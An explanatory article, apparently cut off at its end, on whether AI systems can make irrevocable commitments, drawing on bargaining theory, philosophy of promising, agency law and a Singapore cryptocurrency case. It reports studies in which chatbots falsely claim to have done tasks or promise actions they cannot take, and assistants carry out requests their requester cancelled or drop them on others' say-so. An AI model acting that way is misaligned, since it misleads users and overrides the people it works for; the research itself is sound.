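# Irrevocable commitments by AI systems: promises that cannot be revised, reversibility and lock-in

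## What makes a commitment irrevocable

An irrevocable commitment is one that its maker has no power to withdraw. People and institutions come close to this when they sign contracts, lock money away until a fixed date or write rules that bind their successors. Economists have studied the practice since at least the 1950s, at first as a bargaining tactic. In the 1990s computer scientists applied the idea of commitment to software agents, which are programs that act and deal with one another on someone's behalf. AI systems now raise the questions of whether a machine, especially one that could rewrite its own code, can bind itself and what anyone would gain or lose from such a commitment.

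### Commitments and promises

A commitment is a present act that limits what an agent will, may or can do later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, defines commitment more narrowly, as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. This definition excludes an agent that keeps its word only because it accepts that it should. The survey calls a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. Credibility is separate from irrevocability, since an agent may be unable to back out and still fail to convince anyone of that.

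A promise is a commitment that its maker owes to a particular party, the creditor, who can hold the maker to it. A promise to repay a loan has a creditor, unlike a resolution to give up smoking. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) wrote this relation as C(x, y, G, p), where the debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p, and G is the group whose conventions apply and which settles disputes. The debtor discharges the commitment by bringing about p, and revokes it, which Singh calls cancelling, by withdrawing it.

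An earlier version of Singh's scheme attached a cancellation clause to each commitment, stating when the debtor could withdraw. The debtor can cancel the commitment at will if the clause is set to "true", and the commitment is irrevocable if it is set to "false". In Singh's view, most of the interesting cases lie in between, such as a commitment that the debtor can cancel only after cancelling another one. The clause restricts only the debtor, so the creditor may still have the power to release the debtor.

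Revoking a promise also differs from breaking it. A borrower who refuses to pay has broken her promise but not revoked it, because she still owes the money. "No power to withdraw" can therefore mean either that the maker has no standing to cancel the promise or that the maker has no practical way to act against it. An ordinary debt is irrevocable only in the first sense, because the borrower cannot cancel it by saying so but can still fail to pay.

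All of this assumes that the maker can keep the promise, and chatbots often cannot. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave language models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent the next morning. In one set-up, where the models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, four fairly small open-weight models failed in 45.9 percent of their responses. Most failures were promises that nothing in the set-up could carry out, and the rest were claims to have already done the task. The automatic checker was somewhat too strict, but the failure rate is still at least 31.5 percent after correcting for its false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4 percent, though the same model did the grading.

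If a chatbot says "I will remind you tomorrow" but will not run tomorrow, its promise does not limit anything it does later. By the definition above, it has made no commitment, revocable or irrevocable. If it schedules the reminder with a tool before it replies, the same words describe a real commitment.

### Why an agent may gain by losing an option

An extra option can harm its holder, even though he doesn't have to use it, when another party acts on a prediction of what he will do. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described such situations in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which is also a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In that book, Schelling (1980) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper knows that he will have good reason to go to the police once he is free. The freedom to inform, which is worth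 having in almost any other situation, prevents the prisoner's release.

The kidnapper and the prisoner therefore both look for a way to commit the prisoner to silence. Schelling suggests that if the prisoner has already done something that would expose him to blackmail, he could confess it. If he hasn't, he could do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. He could still go to the police afterwards, but the kidnapper could then reveal his secret, so it is safer to let him go.

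Both sides gain in the kidnapper's case, but the same tactic also works at an opponent's expense. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying the house for $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying it. If the seller knows this, their best option is to accept $16,000.

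Schelling calls such a bet irrevocable but points out that, although the buyer cannot withdraw, the seller and the third party can cancel it without him. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party collects nothing. On Schelling's account, the commitment is irrevocable only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach.

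### Norms, incentives and constraints

Accepting a norm limits what an agent may do, an incentive limits what it will do, and a constraint limits what it can do. A small loan shows why the difference matters.

A borrower asks for a loan of 40, which she can turn into 100, and promises to repay 60. If she repays, the lender gains 20 and she gains 40. If she defaults, the lender loses 40 and she keeps the whole 100. Once she has the money, she gains 60 more by defaulting than by repaying. A lender who expects her to act in her own interest will refuse the loan, so neither gains anything, though both would have gained from a loan she repaid.

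Suppose first that she accepts a norm of keeping promises. The payoffs are unchanged, so she would still be 60 richer if she defaulted, but she regards that as ruled out. The lender, however, cannot see whether she accepts the norm. If he puts the chance that she will honour it at *p*, he expects to gain 20*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. If he knows only that half the borrowers in town are honest, he will refuse to lend even to an honest one.

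This probability is hard to estimate for AI systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that people can describe legal threats and social norms to agents built on language models, but that it is unclear how reliably the agents will respond.

An incentive, such as a penalty for default, can change the borrower's choice. If the penalty is *F*, she gets 40 by repaying and 100 − *F* by defaulting, so she repays whenever *F* is above 60. If only three defaults in four are penalized, *F* has to be above 80. Courts impose such penalties, which is why Schelling describes a corporation's "right" to be sued as the power to make a promise, and so to borrow money.

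The penalty need not be money. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson), a review of research on commitment devices, separates soft commitments, which carry only psychological costs, from hard ones, which carry actual costs. Enough guilt would secure the loan as well as a fine would. But a borrower who repays to avoid guilt is responding to an incentive and may default if the sum at stake grows, whereas one who treats default as ruled out does not weigh the guilt against the sum.

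This arrangement has the same weakness as the house buyer's bet. Suppose the penalty is 70, payable to a third party. With 100 in hand, the borrower can offer that party 5 for a release and threaten to repay the lender otherwise. The threat is believable because she keeps 40 if she repays and 30 if she pays the penalty. The third party gets nothing if she repays, so it prefers to take the 5. The borrower keeps 95, and the lender loses his 40. A lender who foresees this will ask who would receive the penalty and whether that party ever makes deals.

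A constraint removes the option. For example, the 100 might go into an account that pays the lender 60 before it pays the borrower anything. The lender then has to judge only the account and the venture, not the borrower's character or the courts. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault and the sign on a truck stating that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. But even a perfect constraint does not ensure that the borrower can pay. If the venture brings in 30, the lender gets 30 and loses 10.

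A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes breaking a commitment or makes it impossible, so the term covers both the penalty and the account. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare put the two on a single scale, describing a device as making certain choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". This simplifies the mathematics but hides a practical difference. Somebody has to impose a penalty after the breach, and by then may have a reason not to, whereas the account prevents the breach in the first place.

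With a strong enough norm, penalty or constraint, the borrower ends up with 40 instead of nothing. She gives up the prospect of 100, but no lender who foresaw that outcome would have made the loan.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls an AI system's commitment irrevocable may have any of these in mind:

- The maker cannot withdraw the commitment.
- The maker could withdraw it but will not.
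- Nobody can undo the effects at an acceptable cost.
- The long-run course of the world can no longer vary much.

A commitment is irrevocable only if its maker cannot withdraw it. Saying that the maker will not withdraw is a prediction based on its character or incentives. That may be enough for the lender, since he gets his 60 either way, but a maker who is able to withdraw might do so if the temptation grows, a mistake comes to light, or the software is updated.

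*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes two military systems. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer act. The survey calls the mechanism "largely irrevocable" because there would be little chance to override it once it was triggered. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system, so the result was as final as if they had had no override.

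This kind of finality is called irreversibility, and it is a property of a commitment's effects. It doesn't depend on whether the maker could have withdrawn the commitment beforehand, so all four combinations of revocable or irrevocable commitments with reversible or irreversible effects occur. One of the examples below uses a smart contract, a blockchain program that automatically carries out the terms of an agreement.

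| | Reversible effects | Irreversible effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Revocable commitment** | An assistant schedules a reminder for tomorrow and can delete it until then. A reminder sent by mistake does no lasting damage. | An assistant undertakes to erase a user's only copy of some records at midnight. It can drop the plan until midnight; afterwards nobody can restore them. |
| **Irrevocable commitment** | A purchasing agent places a deposit in a smart contract that pays a supplier on Friday. The agent cannot stop the payment, but the supplier can send the money back. | An AI system controls a weapon that fires on a set trigger, with no override, on the pattern of Perimeter. |

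The loan is in the same category as the smart contract. The lender needs to know that the borrower cannot back out, but does not need the payment to be impossible to refund. Binding an agent can therefore provide much of its benefit without irreversible effects, and a mistaken commitment does far less damage when its effects can be reversed.

This does not hold for every commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that an AI system could earn trust by credibly committing to erase any private information that people reveal to it, which humans cannot reliably do. The user wants this erasure to be irreversible, because information that can be restored can also leak. Deterrent threats, too, often depend on irreparable harm.

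Lock-in is an event after which the range of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of the world is much smaller. An irrevocable commitment need not cause lock-in, since a loan can be irrevocable without fixing anything beyond the loan itself. Lock-in can also happen without any commitment, as when a species goes extinct. An objection to lock-in therefore applies to only some irrevocable commitments, and it also applies to many things that are not commitments.

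### Why AI raises the question anew

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make commitments of this kind. Software might provide one, since a developer can copy an agent exactly and other parties can in principle read its code or test it before relying on it. But whoever controls the software can rewrite it, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists code that changes after inspection and code that nobody can fully inspect among the obstacles to such commitments.

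## Who can cancel a promise, and whether an agent can bind itself

An agent that controls its own software could write a commitment into its code and later remove it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes raised the same difficulty about kings and parliaments in *Leviathan* (1651), and philosophers still use his argument to question whether people can make binding promises to themselves. The usual answer is that somebody else must hold the power to cancel the promise. In practice, an AI assistant may not be able to keep track of who that is.

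### Hobbes's argument

In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, which Renascence Editions reproduces online, Hobbes argues that a sovereign is not subject to the laws he makes. The sovereign may be "an assembly or one man", so the argument covers a legislature as well as a king. It runs as follows:

1. Whoever can bind can release. A sovereign who can make a law can also repeal it.
2. If someone is bound only to himself, he is the one who binds, so he can release himself whenever he likes.
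3. Whoever can be free whenever he likes is free already.
4. Therefore "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

Only the person to whom a promise is made can cancel it. A borrower who promises to repay a loan, for example, cannot cancel the debt herself. The claim that whoever can bind can release therefore does not hold for promises, though it does for a sovereign's laws. Someone who makes a promise to himself can still cancel it, because he is also the person to whom it was made.

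Marcus Singer's 1959 version of the argument avoids the mistake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets it out. Singer assumes that a duty to someone gives that person a right, that the holder of a right can give it up and so release the other party, and that nobody can release himself from a duty. If all three assumptions are true, nobody can have a duty to himself.

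One can also doubt Hobbes's claim that anyone who can become free at will is already free. Someone who can leave a room whenever he likes is still in the room until he leaves. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made this reply about legislation, arguing that a lawmaker who passes a law that applies to everyone, himself included, has to obey it until he repeals it.

But it is unclear how much such a law matters to the person who made it. Schaab's *Binding Oneself* discusses Daniel Muñoz's example of a sovereign whose law forbids littering. Even if the sovereign has a reason not to break the law, he can avoid breaking it either by keeping his litter or by repealing the ban before he drops it, and the law gives him no reason to prefer the first option.

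### Promises to oneself

Suppose someone promises himself on New Year's Day to spend less time looking at screens. Singer would call this a resolution rather than a promise. A real promise gives somebody the power to hold the maker to it, and here only the maker has that power, so he can release himself whenever he wants.

Connie Rosati answers much as Cohen did. A lender can forgive a debt at any moment, but the borrower owes the money until the lender does. Similarly, a person who can release himself from a promise is bound until he does. In *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, Muñoz also argues that a person can release himself from an obligation.

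Muñoz compares duties to oneself with duties to a very accommodating friend. Suppose he has promised to drive this friend home from the airport, and he knows she will release him if he phones and asks. Muñoz thinks this promise gives him no reason to drive, only a reason not to leave her waiting without a call. Schaab disagrees, arguing that the duty disappears only if Muñoz phones, so if he stays home without calling, he breaks his promise even though his friend would have released him.

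Someone who makes a promise to herself has no one else to ask for release. If merely deciding to watch a film releases her from a promise to avoid screens, the promise is impossible to break. Muñoz accepts something close to this. He calls rights against oneself "finkish", meaning that they vanish under the conditions in which someone would otherwise violate them. Paul Schofield objects that such a duty does not bind anyone, and compares the person who has it to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs.

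Schaab replies that releasing oneself takes more than a change of mind. He cites Yuliya Kanygina, who compares a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado with a leading scientist who does so after carefully concluding that the possible breakthrough is worth the risk. Kanygina argues that only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself. Schaab suggests that people owe some duties to themselves in a particular role. For example, a philosopher who owes it to himself, as a philosopher, to work on a paper cannot release himself from that duty just because he would rather play video games, since that wish has nothing to do with his being a philosopher.

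If either account is right, people can break promises to themselves, and Hobbes's conclusion is too strong. But neither account makes such a promise irrevocable. Both assume that the maker has the power of release and only restrict its use. The restriction would not reassure anyone else either. A lender gains little from a borrower's promise to herself to repay, because the borrower also judges whether her reasons for dropping it were good enough.

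### Laws that try to bind later parliaments

Under British constitutional doctrine, a parliament cannot bind its successors, since any later parliament can repeal what an earlier one enacted. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, for example, allowed the House of Commons to call an early election only if two thirds of its members voted for one. In 2019 the government failed to reach two thirds, so Parliament set an election date by passing a short Act, which needed only a simple majority.

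The doctrine goes further than Hobbes's argument, because the later parliament usually has different members. They never agreed to the earlier law, but they inherit the power to repeal it with their office. Hobbes thought people in office should be free to correct mistakes. Later in the same chapter, he writes that a judge who comes to think an earlier ruling was unfair must decide the next such case the other way, because "no man's error becomes his own law".

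Many countries avoid the problem with a constitution that the legislature cannot amend by an ordinary vote. This moves the power of repeal to a different body, such as a larger majority or the voters in a referendum. In Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022), the legal scholar Oren Perez points out that constitutional protection takes scarce political capital to obtain and is not foolproof, so he looks at ways to bind future governments without relying on a constitution.

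One of Perez's examples is climate legislation in the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Both countries set up an independent body that advises the government and reports on its progress. A later government could cut that body's budget or refuse to appoint members, but Perez expects this to have severe political repercussions. Later governments can therefore still repeal these laws, but doing so is politically harder.

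Other methods leave successors with things that are hard to remove. A mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, promoted speed bumps, which are harder for a later mayor to reverse than a lower speed limit. Perez also compares two attempts to secure music teaching. As mayor of New York, Michael Bloomberg required schools to teach music, but his successors could easily change those rules. The council of Orange, in Australia, invested in a new conservatorium, which would be much harder to abolish.

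Software can do something similar. On the website stickK, users stake money that they lose if they miss a goal, and a referee of their choice can report on them. Perez imagines a stricter, irrevocable version in which sensors check the user's conduct and the contract runs automatically. He warns that binding mechanisms can lock people into bad arrangements and should come with a way out. He thinks a way out is most important for software, because courts and parliaments have less control over code that runs by itself.

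### The creditor's power of release

Hobbes's argument does not apply to an ordinary promise between two people, because the person who receives the promise, not the person who makes it, can cancel it. If Ben owes Ann $5 for a coffee, he cannot cancel the debt, but she can by saying the coffee was her treat. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, credit this account of the creditor's power of release to the philosopher David Owens. They treat the power as part of what Stephen Darwall describes as the standing to make claims on another person.

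Rank does not affect who can cancel a promise. Ben's debt to Ann does not disappear if he becomes her manager, or if her manager tells him to forget about it.

In some cases nobody can cancel a promise. Daniel Kading, one of Singer's early critics, pointed out that people make promises to the dying. Once the creditor is dead, the maker still has the obligation, but no one can release him from it. This is a problem if circumstances change in a way that the creditor would have recognized as a good reason for release.

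### Binding a later self through someone else

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind.

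This arrangement contains two commitments. The document takes away the husband's power to stop the transfer by himself. His wife's promise is meant to ensure that she won't help him stop it, but she made that promise to him. In middle age he could say that he releases her from it and then ask for her consent, which would allow him to stop the transfer.

The young man tries to prevent this by telling his wife that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard him as no longer existing and treat her husband as somebody else. Parfit thinks she might then plausibly believe that the middle-aged man cannot release her, because she gave her promise to the young one. If so, she is like someone who made a promise to a dying friend. If the two men are the same person, the arrangement depends on her continuing to refuse a husband who has released her.

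Psychiatrists and lawyers call a similar arrangement a "Ulysses contract." In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he asks to be released. In psychiatry, a person with a recurring illness such as bipolar disorder states while well that doctors should treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time, because she expects that refusal to come from the illness.

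Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't swim to the Sirens, but the rope would have been useless if his crew had untied him when he asked. A patient who leaves advance instructions likewise depends on doctors to follow them even when she later tells them to stop. The doctors may hesitate, and the law may not allow them to go ahead if she still has the capacity to decide.

Self-binding works in these cases because the agent gives someone else the power of release or removes the option of backing out. This is consistent with Hobbes, whose conclusion concerns a person bound *only* to himself. The Russian relies on his wife and the courts, and Ulysses on his crew. An AI system's commitment device must also lie outside its control. The system keeps the power of release if it can persuade, replace or overrule whoever is supposed to hold it.

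### Whether the later self has a complaint

Parfit's middle-aged Russian could object that his younger self, with whom he no longer agrees, gave away his land. Schofield thinks such objections can be justified. On his account, people owe it to themselves not to harm their future selves or severely limit their later choices, so the older Russian could legitimately demand that the younger one leave him free to choose. The younger man cannot waive that demand because he does not yet have the older man's point of view.

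The philosopher Matej Cíbik reaches a similar view about tattoos. He imagines Amy, an 18-year-old who gets the name and image of her favourite pop star tattooed on her face, neck and hands. Cíbik thinks she acts wrongly because she forces her later self to display a devotion that is unlikely to last.

The opposite answer is that nobody has wronged the Russian, because he signed the document himself. It rests on the old legal maxim that a willing party is never wronged, which Kant used in an argument about who may pass laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*. It also fits ordinary prudence. People agree to painful surgery next month to avoid more pain in later years, and nobody thinks they mistreat their later selves by doing so. Schaab points out that it would usually be wrong to force the same operation on one person to spare several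 others smaller pains. If people have duties to their later selves, those duties must be much weaker than duties to strangers.

Schaab also objects to Schofield that a choice can create the wishes behind the later complaint. Suppose a philosopher plays video games, misses a deadline and regrets it. Had he worked on the paper instead, he might have grown tired of it and stopped caring about the deadline. In that case, his choice to play did not frustrate an interest that he would have had anyway. The objection does not apply to the young Russian, because the older man would presumably have wanted the land whether or not he had signed.

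The maxim does not settle the Russian's case either, since the young man was willing and the older one is not. Much depends on why the later self disagrees. A patient who refuses treatment during an episode may be grateful, once she recovers, that she was treated anyway, in which case her refusal was a poor guide to what she wanted. The Russian may have changed his mind after years of thought and may never change it back, so his complaint is stronger. It would be stronger still if no one, not even his wife, could revoke the document.

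### Pledges with no clear creditor

Many people may rely on a company's public pledge to follow a rule, but it is often unclear who can release the company from the pledge or insist that it comply. The company can then withdraw by announcing a new rule. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

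Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that a person can take on an obligation toward someone else while keeping the power to release herself from it. On this view, a company that secretly ignored its pledge would wrong the people it made the pledge to, but it might not wrong them if it withdrew the pledge openly. Outsiders would at least know whether the pledge still held, but they could not count on it lasting.

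### Whether AI assistants respect the creditor's power

Companies now put AI assistants into shared chat channels, where an assistant may make a promise to one person and then hear from another that it is no longer needed. Wei and colleagues tested what language models do in this situation. They use "standing" for the right to release a particular promise. If an agent owes a creditor *y* the commitment *c*, the people with standing over it are

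St(*c*) = {*y*} ∪ {*z* : *y* named *z* to decide on *c*} ∪ {*z* : the operator's policy lets *z* release *c*}.

The operator is whoever runs the assistant. A junior colleague can cancel the promise if the creditor put him in charge of the matter, but a manager cannot cancel it merely because she outranks the creditor.

In each scripted episode, an employee asks the assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as ordering 12 monitor arms when a quote arrives. The script includes the assistant's promise, which is worded the same way regardless of who later cancels. Then somebody cancels, unrelated messages follow, and an automatic notice shows that the condition has been met. The person who cancels may be the creditor, a delegate, another colleague, the creditor's manager or a bot. Some messages are only hints that the task is unnecessary or second-hand reports that the creditor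 no longer wants it. In one variant, the creditor cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead.

Wei and colleagues combined 15 such situations with two policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of task and three wordings, for a total of 1,440 episodes. They used two kinds of task to tune the prompts and reported results on the other 1,080 episodes. They counted two kinds of error separately. An assistant commits an *override* if it carries out a promise after someone with standing has released it from the promise. It commits an *unauthorized release* if it drops a promise, without asking the creditor, because someone without standing said so. Counting only one kind would be misleading, because an assistant could avoid every override by dropping all its promises, or every unauthorized release by never dropping any.

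The table gives the rates for the six models in percent, first without a policy and then with one that states who may cancel.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody cancelled | Override | Unauthorized release | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead after all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 → 6 | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 94 → 89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 → 6 | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 100 → 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 → 67 | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 67 → 44 |
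| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 → 25 | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 72 → 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 → 28 | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 72 → 44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 8 → 0 |

Two of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, often carried out promises that the creditor or her delegate had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged the cancellation but did the task anyway a few turns later. Llama mostly forgot its promises, since it dropped them about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when someone without the authority to cancel them had tried to.

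Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely made that mistake, but they often let someone other than the creditor cancel the promise. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs after a colleague directly cancelled it and in 97 percent after a manager did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 83 and 100 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol's overall rate of unauthorized release is much lower because it usually asked the creditor when a colleague only hinted at cancelling or when a bot sent the notice. It dropped the promise after 22 percent of colleagues' hints, but after 86 percent of managers' hints.

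In such a channel, only the creditor and anyone she has authorized are supposed to be able to cancel a promise, but in practice a colleague can usually cancel it too. This makes the promise less secure than an ordinary promise between people, even though the assistant has no right to withdraw it.

These rates come from an artificial, English-only workplace where only the creditor answers questions, whereas in a real office a colleague might object or explain himself. One kind of task was also defective because the assistant had to post an announcement whose text it never received. This accounts for every promise that GPT-6.1 Sol dropped when nobody had cancelled, but leaving the task out does not change the main findings. Many estimates are imprecise because there were only five or six kinds of task, and most runs used a single sample with the models' extended reasoning switched off. When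 Wei and colleagues switched it on, overrides fell from 67 to 33 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53 to 9 percent for Gemma, but without a policy both models made more unauthorized releases.

Under the one-paragraph policy, only the requester or someone she had named could cancel a request, managers had no automatic authority, and the assistant was to check with the requester if anyone else tried to cancel. This mostly fixed the larger models' deference. GPT-6.1 Sol handled 81 percent of episodes entirely correctly, up from 50 percent, and Qwen3.8-27B handled 63 percent, up from 35 percent. But the policy did little to reduce the smaller models' overrides, and GPT-6 Luna's became more frequent.

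Wei and colleagues then gave the models some of the missing information in a note after every message, which named the creditor and described the promise as open. The note reduced unauthorized releases for most models, but it raised Gemma's override rate from 53 to 74 percent because it still called the promise open after the creditor had cancelled it. When the note also recorded valid releases, Gemma's rate fell to 32 percent. The smaller models mainly needed a record of whether they still owed the task, while the larger ones needed the rule about who could cancel.

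An assistant can keep such a record itself. Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise, its creditor and any change in its status, leaving out GPT-6.1 Sol because it had made no overrides. With the ledger and no policy, overrides fell from 67 to 6 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 21 to 0 percent for GPT-6 Luna. But in 42 to 85 percent of the relevant runs, the models also recorded a cancellation as valid when it came from someone without standing, and then acted on that entry. After subtracting the promises Gemma would have dropped anyway, its unauthorized releases rose from 11 to 55 percent.

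The ledger and the policy worked best together. GPT-6 Luna handled 83 percent of episodes correctly with both, compared with 49 percent with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

The policy decides who has standing to cancel a promise, so it matters who writes the policy. In the study, the assistant and its creditors belong to the same company. If an assistant promised an outside supplier that it would place an order, and its operator's policy let the operator cancel that promise, the supplier would have no more security than a subject has against Hobbes's sovereign. To rely on the promise, the supplier would need to know what the policy was and that the operator could not change it alone.

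## Commitments made under an imprecise mandate

A mandate is the instruction and authority under which an agent acts for someone else, called the principal. It is imprecise if it leaves open what the agent may commit the principal to. If a company tells its AI agent to "get us monitor arms before the office move, at a sensible price", the mandate plainly covers an order for 12 arms at the usual price, but it may not cover a three-year supply contract with a discount on the first delivery. A supplier who deals with the agent usually cannot see what the company told it to do, and often the company has not decided exactly what the agent may agree to.

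Suppose the agent signs the three-year contract and the company wants to get out of it. If the supplier will not release the company, a court has to decide whether the company may withdraw anyway and which party pays for the misunderstanding.

### Authority and the other party's reliance

Courts first answered these questions for human agents. Under common law, an agent has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Past dealings, trade custom and the stakes help determine what a vague instruction authorizes. A buyer who signs the three-year contract probably has actual authority if the company has signed several like it, but probably not if the company has only placed single orders.

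Apparent authority depends on what the principal has shown the other party. If a company gives someone the title of head of purchasing, suppliers may reasonably believe that she can sign three-year contracts. Her signature then binds the company even if the company privately told her not to sign for more than one year. The supplier's belief must rest on something the principal did, so an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

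A principal can also approve an unauthorized contract afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. It can do so expressly or by its conduct, such as by accepting the goods once it knows the terms. It has to ratify the whole contract, so the company cannot keep the discounted first delivery and reject the remaining three years. In American law, the supplier can still withdraw until the company ratifies.

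Under apparent authority, the supplier's reasonable belief prevails over the company's real intention, because a company that could rely on its private intention would have a free option to leave the contract. Suppose the contract price is 100 per arm and the market price is equally likely to fall to 80 or rise to 120. If it falls, the company denies that it wanted a long contract and buys elsewhere. If it rises, the company keeps the contract, and the supplier gets 20 less per arm than the market would pay. The supplier therefore expects to lose 10 per arm, whereas he would lose nothing on average if the contract bound both sides. He would charge more or refuse to deal with agents.

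The company can also prevent the misunderstanding more easily than the supplier can, since it chose the agent, wrote the instruction and could have told suppliers about any limit. This argument is weaker when the deal is so odd that the supplier should have asked about it. The rule allows for that by protecting only reasonable beliefs.

A human agent who exceeds her authority usually has to compensate the other party. A software agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so the loss falls on the company or the supplier unless one of them has a claim against the developer.

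### Software as the user's tool

Legislators have mostly treated software as a tool, which avoids the question of whether it has authority. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, completed a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who used the system to carry it out, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attributing it. If it is unclear who that person is, the guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

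A user cannot avoid attribution merely because they did not know what the system was doing or did not expect the result. Under article 5, no one can challenge a contract solely because no human reviewed it. In a country that enacted these articles, the three-year contract would count as the company's own act, however the company had understood its instruction. The supplier would not have to prove that the company had led him to believe the agent had authority.

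The United States reached a similar position earlier through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Section 14 allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms.

Section 10 contains an exception for people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. A customer who types 120 instead of 12 can cancel if the seller's site gave him no chance to catch the error. He must also tell the seller promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The seller bears the cost, which is reasonable because a confirmation page would have prevented the problem. But the exception covers only errors made by an individual, so a company whose own AI agent orders 120 arms would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

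### Trades that the contract called irreversible

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a cryptocurrency case in the Singapore Court of Appeal, shows how hard it can be to prove such a mistake. An exchange had cancelled trades that two programs made at about 250 times the market rate.

Quoine ran the exchange and made about 98 percent of its market-making trades, which come from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its offers. The program stopped placing them, and over the next six days the list of open offers shrank.

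On 19 April, because the market was thin, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Some of the remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The usual rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin.

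Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued, citing a term in the exchange's user agreement that a filled order "is irreversible".

Quoine argued that this term bound only its users, but the court held that it bound Quoine as well. Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website a month earlier, in which it mentioned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The user agreement allowed Quoine to change the terms at any time, with or without notice. Quoine could change the terms for the future, but the judges held that users needed a reasonable way to learn of a change so that they could decide whether to keep using the exchange. Posting the statement without comment was not enough.

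That left the law of mistake, which in Singapore offers two ways out of a contract:

- At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it.
- In equity, a body of rules that lets judges correct unfair results, the mistaken party may cancel if the other should have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably.

Both rules depend on what the other party knew, and a trading program does not know anything. The court therefore looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trade. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake.

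B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had added the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He had already lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He learned of Quoine's breakdown only after the trades, and the email he sent Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown reflected what he knew by then.

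The majority also found that the two customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. Both programs had set the price as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. The four judges in the majority included Singapore's Chief Justice and a former Chief Justice of Australia, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

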